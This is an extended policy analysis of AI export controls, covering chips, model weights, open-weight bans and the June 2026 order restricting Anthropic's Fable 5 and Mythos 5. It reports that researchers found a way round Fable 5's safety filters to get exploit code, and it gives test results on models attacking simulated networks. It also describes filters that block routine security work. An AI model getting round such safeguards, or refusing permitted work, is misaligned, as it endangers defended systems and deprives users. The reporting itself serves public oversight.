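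Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware.

The gap in ability between the models is much smaller than the gap in total compute. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading American models, in an assessment summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten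 attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. In a harder test with 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the American models did so in about 20 cases. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help.

Moonshot has also been accused of distillation, so Kimi K3 may not show what a Chinese company could do with its own compute alone. Even so, China, with about a seventh of America's compute, has produced a model that can sometimes break into a weakly defended network unaided.

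Critics take results like this as proof that the controls backfired. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that the controls drove China towards self-sufficiency and did little to slow its AI, and cites the model that DeepSeek built with less advanced chips and released in January 2025. *The LLM Mirage* adds that DeepSeek and Tencent trained leading models on chips that complied with the rules. But those chips were still powerful, because the versions that Nvidia made for China in 2022 and 2023 exchanged data with other chips more slowly but did arithmetic as fast as before. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of what a Chinese company can do without good chips.

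McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's production estimates support the claim about Huawei, but they fit less well with a claim that the controls have kept Chinese models far behind.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Limits on finished chips gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which probably helped it. Limits on memory and manufacturing equipment kept Huawei from meeting that demand. Without the equipment controls, the chip controls might have done little more than give Huawei a protected market. China's government also wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of what the US allowed. In 2025, according to IFP, its regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, apparently to promote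 Chinese chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. The best Chinese models trail American ones by far less, because Chinese developers can also rent chips, buy smuggled ones, learn from published research and use the chips they have more efficiently. The shortage probably does more to limit how many customers Chinese developers can serve and how many experiments they can run than to lower the quality of their best model at any one time.

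### Checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress want chips to report their location so that smuggling can be caught sooner. Satellite navigation would not work because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server in a known place. The chip replies with a coded proof of its identity.

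No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply five thousandths of a second later. The message and reply together covered at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but not make it arrive earlier, so a fast reply rules out distant places, although it doesn't reveal the chip's exact address.

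The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that inspections work only if they are unannounced, because an owner with a few days' warning can hide violations. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when negotiators were still discussing whether to include it in the annual defence act.

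The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

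Nvidia publicly objects to back doors, kill switches and spyware. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text expressly does not require a kill switch or anything else that could hinder the chip's operation. That makes the check less intrusive than the Clipper chip, but it also means a smuggled chip would keep working after failing the check. Foreign customers may also be as suspicious of the check as they were of American encryption. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20.

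Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new security weaknesses and burden honest companies. He would rather the government vet customers better, watch resellers and cloud companies more closely, and work with allies.

The most careful assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is lukewarm. It finds that delay-based checks would be affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also finds significant shortcomings that supporters have not taken seriously enough. A chip that stops responding might be in China, but it might also be broken or unplugged, so someone has to check in person. CSET therefore recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

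Someone would have to employ those inspectors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether devices built into chips can substitute for institutions that enforce the law, and by CSET's account they cannot. The checks also would not affect rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company used it all day.

### Which dangerous uses need a lot of chips?

Chip controls matter most for projects that need thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model or running one on a very large scale. An intelligence service that wanted to run ten thousand copies of a model at once to search for software flaws would need a data centre, and with half as many chips it could run about half as many copies.

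Much military AI does not need advanced chips. *The LLM Mirage* reports that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest chatbots, on devices roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. It also describes a Chinese image dataset for training a system to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. These examples support the paper's objection to compute-based rules. The paper adds that because the government never defined which harms it wanted to prevent, officials could easily trade away the compute thresholds when commercial priorities changed.

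The examples are convincing about narrow weapons but are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, where more compute has reliably produced more ability. Even for general-purpose models, size is only loosely linked to danger. Caputo argued in 2025 that improvements were coming more from letting models reason for longer before answering, and less from enlarging the first stage of training. If so, laws that single out models by their training compute could miss dangerous ones. This change weakens chip controls less, because longer reasoning also requires chips.

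Chip controls do little to stop criminals. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Someone who can spend £65 on a hosted model doesn't need to buy a restricted chip, and neither does someone who runs a small open-weight model at home. At most, chip controls might delay a foreign developer in training the model that such a person uses.

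## Can governments control model weights?

Everything the chips produce in training a model ends up in one file of weights. While the file stays on the developer's computers, a government knows who holds it and can punish the company for letting it out. But once the developer publishes it, strangers in many countries can have copies within minutes. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 open letter in which technology companies defended open models, concedes that the original developer cannot control weights after they are released.

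A rule on weights therefore has to have most of its effect before the weights are published. The United States has written one such rule, but abandoned it two days before companies had to comply.

### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule capping chip exports by country also put model weights on the Commerce Control List, as 4E091. The control on weights covered only closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, it also excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at a third of their full speed on 8-bit numbers would reach that threshold in about 175 days. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the conditions but expected the most advanced models to do so soon, according to the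 law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

The rule also exempted some private models. A company could take a published model, train it further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training, whichever was higher. A private model was also exempt if somebody had published a more powerful one, as measured by the number of training operations.

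Suppose an American company trains a private model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It needs a licence to send the weights to a customer in India. If a Chinese company then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the American model becomes exempt, though it has not changed. A foreign competitor could therefore lift American controls on a model by publishing one trained with more operations.

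This exemption made sense, because requiring a license for a model's weights achieves little when people can download a more powerful model for free. The 1996 encryption rules made no such exception for products already available abroad. But the number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's power. A model trained on another model's answers can reach the same ability with much less computing, so it might be dangerous even though it stays below the threshold.

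According to CEPA's *Curbing Code*, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights in 2024 but kept the option to restrict them later. The January rule followed that advice. It was stricter about foreign companies because it also covered some weights produced outside the United States, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

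Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule imposed burdensome requirements and "downgraded" dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. These objections mostly concern the chip caps, and the announcement does not mention model weights. It promises a replacement rule but gives no date.

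So nobody can say from experience how well 4E091 would have worked. According to Lawfare, the United States first enforced export controls on access to an AI model with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. That order concerned models that Anthropic was hosting.

### Publication, at home and abroad

Weights reach everyone most easily when a developer publishes them legally. The American rule allowed this, and American companies still do it. Meta, for example, planned in August 2026 to release the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model.

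American law has even less effect on publication abroad. An essay in Lawfare pointed out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open licence the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons for Chinese companies to publish model weights, including publicity, investment and the chance to sell cloud services to people who already use the model. He also points to the chip shortage, which makes it hard for a company to serve its users while it trains the next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own chips. American chip controls may therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish, which would make controls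 on weights less useful.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep some legal rights over them. According to Sharma, Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. A big cloud company will probably respect such a clause because Moonshot could sue it, but a criminal with a downloaded copy has little reason to.

### Theft

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, somebody may steal them. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, explains that a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Closed-model companies spend heavily to prevent theft, according to CNAS.

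The size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect from theft. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes and take a little over six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying them would take about 26 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard disk.

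Governments can make good security a condition of getting an export licence, although the licence requirement alone does not stop spies. The January 2025 rule did this for large data centres abroad. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists requirements for protecting data, vetting staff and securing supply chains. This is a more promising use of export law than trying to stop publication, because developers also want to prevent competitors from stealing their valuable model weights.

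### Distillation and the accusations against Moonshot

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, lets a competitor reproduce much of that model's ability without obtaining its weights. The new model has its own weights, and the competitor can train it without knowing how the original works.

Anthropic argued against the practice in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets China build better models than its supply of chips would normally allow. In his view, distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

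American complaints grew louder when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of using distillation to steal American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

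These statements do not prove the accusation. Bessent's remark gives no details, and the main text of Amodei's statement does not name Moonshot or describe particular accounts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Kimi K3's ability is weak evidence, because good engineering could explain it too. Some of the similarities between its answers and those of an American model could come from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the internet, some of which any developer who trains on web pages will pick up.

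The American companies' records would be better evidence if they showed groups of accounts sending millions of systematic questions and linked those accounts to Moonshot. Outsiders would find a denial by Moonshot just as hard to check unless the company gave them access to its training data.

Whatever happened in this case, a rule on weights would not have prevented it. The developer has to use its control of accounts to catch distillation before someone trains and publishes a copy, because closing the accounts after that is no use.

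### Should the United States ban Chinese open-weight models?

Since officials could not stop Moonshot from publishing, they considered punishing the company or the Americans who used its model. Sharma reports that they weighed adding Moonshot to the Entity List of restricted customers, which already includes Huawei, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". The restrictions Congress has enacted are much narrower and apply to the government's own purchases. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

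| Measure | Who would have to comply | Who could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American companies that supply Moonshot | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Liability for hosting | American cloud companies and download sites | Foreign hosts, and people with their own machines |
| Sanctions on the developer | American customers and banks | People who already have a copy |
| Purchasing rules | Government agencies and contractors | Everyone else |

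Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for one, and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He wrote that he worries most about an authoritarian government having a more powerful model than any American one. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army, so it would not matter whether anyone publishes the weights. He also worries about people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He agrees that open models may be riskier for such attacks, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, but notes that attackers are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

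Amodei would rather restrict chips, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would hinder Anthropic's competitors, so his position is partly self-interested. But a ban would have helped the company more directly, which makes his argument against one more credible.

Others object that a ban would harm the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices, and warns that other countries would retaliate. An essay in Just Security considers export controls on American open models. These controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a file, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse in the United States.

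### What a ban could reach

The best case for some kind of ban comes from MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks a general ban on open models is a terrible idea, but that the government should outlaw any model that fails a safety test. He answers the objection that bad actors would download it anyway by arguing that they have to get it from somewhere. Many people download models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies.

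MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which works in many countries although criminals ignore the law. But every new gun has to come from a factory or workshop, unlike a new copy of a file. Copyright, another of his examples, is a closer comparison. Pirated films still exist despite copyright law, but legitimate cinemas do not show them and most companies do not keep them on their computers. A ban on a model would probably work similarly. Banks, hospitals and software companies would stop using it almost at once, and some casual users would not bother to look for another copy.

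A ban would make the largest models somewhat harder for determined groups to use, but would have little effect on small ones. Kimi K3 needs dozens of linked processors, so a criminal who could not rent them from an American cloud company would have to find a foreign one or buy very expensive equipment. A small model can run on a home computer. MacCarthy accepts that the main gap is offshore, where American law is hard to enforce against hosts and customers.

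Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Hosting companies are the obvious chokepoints for a model too large to run at home, but it is hard to think of any for a model that fits on a laptop.

A ban might also move people's use of AI to places with less supervision, as Gomes argues. Suppose a small company runs a Chinese model through an American cloud service. The service knows who the customer is and can respond to a court order. If the government bans hosting, the company could run the model on its own machines or rent from a host abroad that keeps no records. It could also switch to a hosted American model, which would put it under closer supervision than before. Which happens more often will depend largely on price, and on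 whether American developers offer models that companies can run themselves when they want to keep their data in-house.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. Countries such as Malaysia like open models because nobody can take them away. A Chinese model on a Malaysian server would keep working whatever Washington decided. But Sharma points out that these countries still depend on the developer for the next version. Although a government cannot recall a published model, it can stop its own companies from publishing a better one.

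### Testing before publication

For these reasons, several opponents of a ban want governments to act before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which how openly a developer may release a model depends on a risk assessment. A developer might publish a model that is bad at planning attacks, offer a more dangerous one only as a hosted service, and withhold the most dangerous models entirely.

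The American government has started to review advanced models, but its voluntary programme apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy calls this short-sighted, because any reason for the government to supervise the safety controls on closed models applies to open ones too. He expects the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards after downloading it, sometimes within minutes. He answers that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too.

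The developer of a closed model can watch for attempts to defeat its safeguards and close the account responsible, but nobody monitors a private copy of an open model. Open models should therefore be tested differently. Testers should measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and the developer should publish it only if the result is acceptable. Anthropic's statement mentions research on new ways of training open models that might make them safer, and testers could check whether models trained in these ways stay safe under determined tampering.

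Tests matter only if somebody can stop the release of a model that fails. The Chinese government would have to stop a Chinese developer, and an American official would have to forbid an American company to publish. American courts have considered such orders before.

### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s lawsuits over encryption, one appeals ruling, *Junger*, held that source code is speech, and another, *Bernstein*, struck down the licensing rules. *Bernstein* was withdrawn, so it is not binding. But according to Export Compliance Daily, Cornell law professor G.S. Hans told the Commerce Department that other courts have relied on *Bernstein*'s reasoning and that AI companies could do the same.

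Those rulings depended on the fact that programmers read each other's code. A lawyer writing in Lawfare argues that weights are different because they only instruct machines and people do not use them to express ideas to each other. *Snuffle*, Daniel Bernstein's program, filled less than four pages and another cryptographer could follow it, but nobody can read a model made of 2.8 trillion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

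An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. The government would then have to meet the strictest test in American constitutional law whenever it restricted them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating models as tools that people use for expression or for non-expressive work, such as designing proteins. Tools of expression get some protection, though less than speech, so a law that forbade models to criticise the government would still fail.

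The middle position seems the most convincing. T.G. Nelson's objection in *Bernstein*, that most people download encryption code to run it and never read it, is much stronger for weights. But scientists do exchange weights and examine them to learn how models work, so publishing them does communicate something. A court could decide that the government may restrict a dangerous model but has to show why.

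The law already protects publication to some extent. The export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and American sanctions law has a similar exception for existing "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review describes both as ways of writing free-speech values into the rules. These exceptions may be one reason Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. If a judge decided that published weights are informational material, sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from paying the company without stopping them from using its model.

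In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Courts might look for safeguards similar to those the Ninth Circuit demanded in *Bernstein*, including a quick licensing decision and prompt review by a judge.

Such protections would make a rule on weights slower and easier to challenge. They would also have helped companies that applied for encryption licences in the 1990s. Evidence would be the difficult part, because a government that wants to block a model that can help design a pathogen will not want to demonstrate this in open court, and a judge who sees only a classified summary may find it hard to tell real danger from excessive caution.

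### What other governments are doing

China has more influence over open-weight models than the United States does, because its companies publish the best ones. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop them from publishing. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so its officials evidently did not think those models were too dangerous. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster took this to mean that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

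On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's policy.

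The American rule has a similar exemption, so neither government tries to control what people can already download. The simplified licence may matter more. If a Chinese developer needs even a quick approval before it publishes a new model, officials can examine the model and refuse. That would close off the largest source of powerful open weights far more effectively than an American ban could. Chinese officials would also be the ones deciding, and they might refuse a licence to keep a military or commercial advantage, or approve a model that worries Americans more than it worries them.

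Most other countries base their export controls on lists they agree on jointly, and these lists are poorly suited to general-purpose AI. SIPRI explains that the lists generally cover software only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, and technical information only if it is "required" for the performance that makes the item controlled. A model trained on labelled radar images to guide a missile might meet these conditions. A general-purpose model that helps an engineer write the missile's software probably would not, because its developer did not design it for missiles. Countries also interpret the conditions differently, so an exporter might need a licence in one country but not another.

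SIPRI suggests that governments add sensitive uses such as facial recognition to the lists, publish clearer guidance, and extend their controls on military end uses to more high-risk buyers. These changes would help with specialised systems but would do little about a published general-purpose model, since the lists generally exempt whatever is in the public domain. Governments could remove that exemption for the most dangerous models, but Chinese companies could go on publishing because China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps the main list of dual-use goods.

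MacCarthy and Amodei conclude that the United States needs an agreement with China on dangerous models. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already work together against child-abuse networks and online fraud. He suggests requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. Amodei thinks China might agree to tests for biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten its people too. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since both governments want that ability.

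## Can governments control who uses a hosted model, and for what?

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, every request runs on computers the developer owns or rents. A government with power over that developer therefore has some power over every user, wherever they live. The United States used this power for the first time in June 2026, with an order aimed at foreigners. Americans lost access too.

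### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to stop people using it to break into computers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Commerce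 had given no details of its security concern.

The government's reasons emerged afterwards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. By his account, the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and they turned to export law only after the company refused.

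Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It said the researchers had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government and Amazon had the same report and could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could easily get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

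On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

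By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to commit staff and computing power to joint research. Lutnick said only that the bureau had evaluated the risks the models "now" presented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new filters and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the public still has no good explanation of why the old filters made an emergency order necessary.

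### Fast but imprecise

One letter on a Friday evening stopped people in every country from using Fable 5, a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No control on encryption ever worked this quickly. Prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann for about three years while copies of PGP kept spreading.

The order was fast but imprecise. Suppose an American company has built Fable 5 into its sales software, and some of its sales staff are Canadian. Anthropic sees requests from one business account and can't tell which employee made each one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that they might have to trace every internal tool and automated program that could pass a foreign employee's request to the model. Few companies could do that over a weekend.

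The order also undermined its own purpose. Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. CEPA observes that the order hurt people using the models to defend computer systems. It also damaged allies' trust in American AI.

Because Commerce gave no reasons, outsiders could not tell whether it was treating Anthropic fairly. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Some critics saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising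 how dangerous its models were. The security concern may have been genuine, but sending a secret letter to one company was a poor way to demonstrate that.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto queries a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. Tech Policy Press describes this as giving the user access to a capability without possession of the technology. If such access counts as an export, the Commerce Department can, without a new law, require licenses for the use of almost any American AI service.

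Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and an advanced AI model is plainly dual-use. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and debate the technical details later.

But the text of the rules makes this difficult. The rule on deemed exports applies only if somebody "releases" technology to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code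 is transferred. The bureau still had those opinions on its website in June.

The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and opponents of the June order can reasonably argue that Congress wouldn't need to grant this power if Commerce already had it. The argument isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Commerce could answer that distillation turns access into a release, because a customer who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also work backwards from ordinary software's object code to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports leave out object code. This reading of the current rules is convincing, but it is a less convincing guide to what the rules should be, because distillation may be far more useful to a competitor than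 slowly reconstructing a program.

Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify. The developer certainly releases the answer to the user, but this argument supports controlling only those answers. It would justify cutting foreigners off from harmless help, such as with recipes and tax forms, only if the developer's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Commerce did not make this argument in its letter, which named the two models but no particular answers.

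The provisions that Commerce did cite are an odd fit for the order. One concerns military-intelligence users and uses in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner. The other lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The abandoned control on model weights would not have helped Commerce, because it did not cover access to a running model.

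Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption ended similarly.

In November, BIS extended its control over remote computing by a different legal route. Under a new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. BIS already has authority over the chips, so it could attach a condition to their use without treating the rental itself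 as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. The rule makes it much harder for Chinese developers to rent large numbers of chips legally, but it is not aimed at ordinary users who put questions to a hosted model.

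### Checking who the customer is

A developer can ask customers for identity documents, check their payment details and look at where they are connecting from. These checks are enough to turn away someone who openly connects from a barred country, but export law requires more. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, sending some controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be completely illegal. The developer therefore has to know each person's nationality, immigration status and location, which people have ways of hiding.

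There is little public evidence on how often identity checks stop a determined user. If chip smugglers can set up front companies that satisfy a server manufacturer, they can presumably do the same to get an AI account, which costs much less. Checks are more useful against casual users, and they give investigators a name to start from. But they also require honest customers to hand over documents, and a small foreign company may find it easier to choose a supplier that doesn't ask for them.

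Developers can be more selective by offering their models' most dangerous abilities only to customers they have vetted individually. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The same partners later received Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

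Vetting helps developers distinguish legitimate requests from criminal ones when the wording is the same. A professional tester and a criminal may both ask a model to break into a bank's server, and the difference is whether the bank agreed to it. No filter can determine that from the request, but a developer that knows the tester's employer and has seen the contract can approve only the tester's request.

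Commerce seems to have trusted vetting more than filters. It restored trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 four days before it restored public access to Fable 5, though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. But a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or lose control of a password. Axios reports that in testing Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw at the core of Windows, so even a brief theft of access could do harm.

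The main burden of limiting access to vetted users falls on the people left out. A large bank can get access more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that the bank depends on. In June Anthropic said it was working on wider access for vetted users but had no clear timetable. Officials made a similar choice in the 1990s, when they exempted banks from encryption controls years before other businesses.

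### Filters

The controls that most users encounter on a hosted model are filters, which developers call classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check each request, and often the answer too, while the main model is working. If a filter flags a request to Fable 5 as too risky, the request goes instead to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The user sees a notice and usually still gets an answer.

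Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups:

| Group | Examples | How Fable 5's filters treat them |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
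| Benign | Debugging, installing security fixes, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk group includes much ordinary professional work, such as the test attacks that companies pay for. Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the filter it added to settle the June dispute interrupts routine programming even more.

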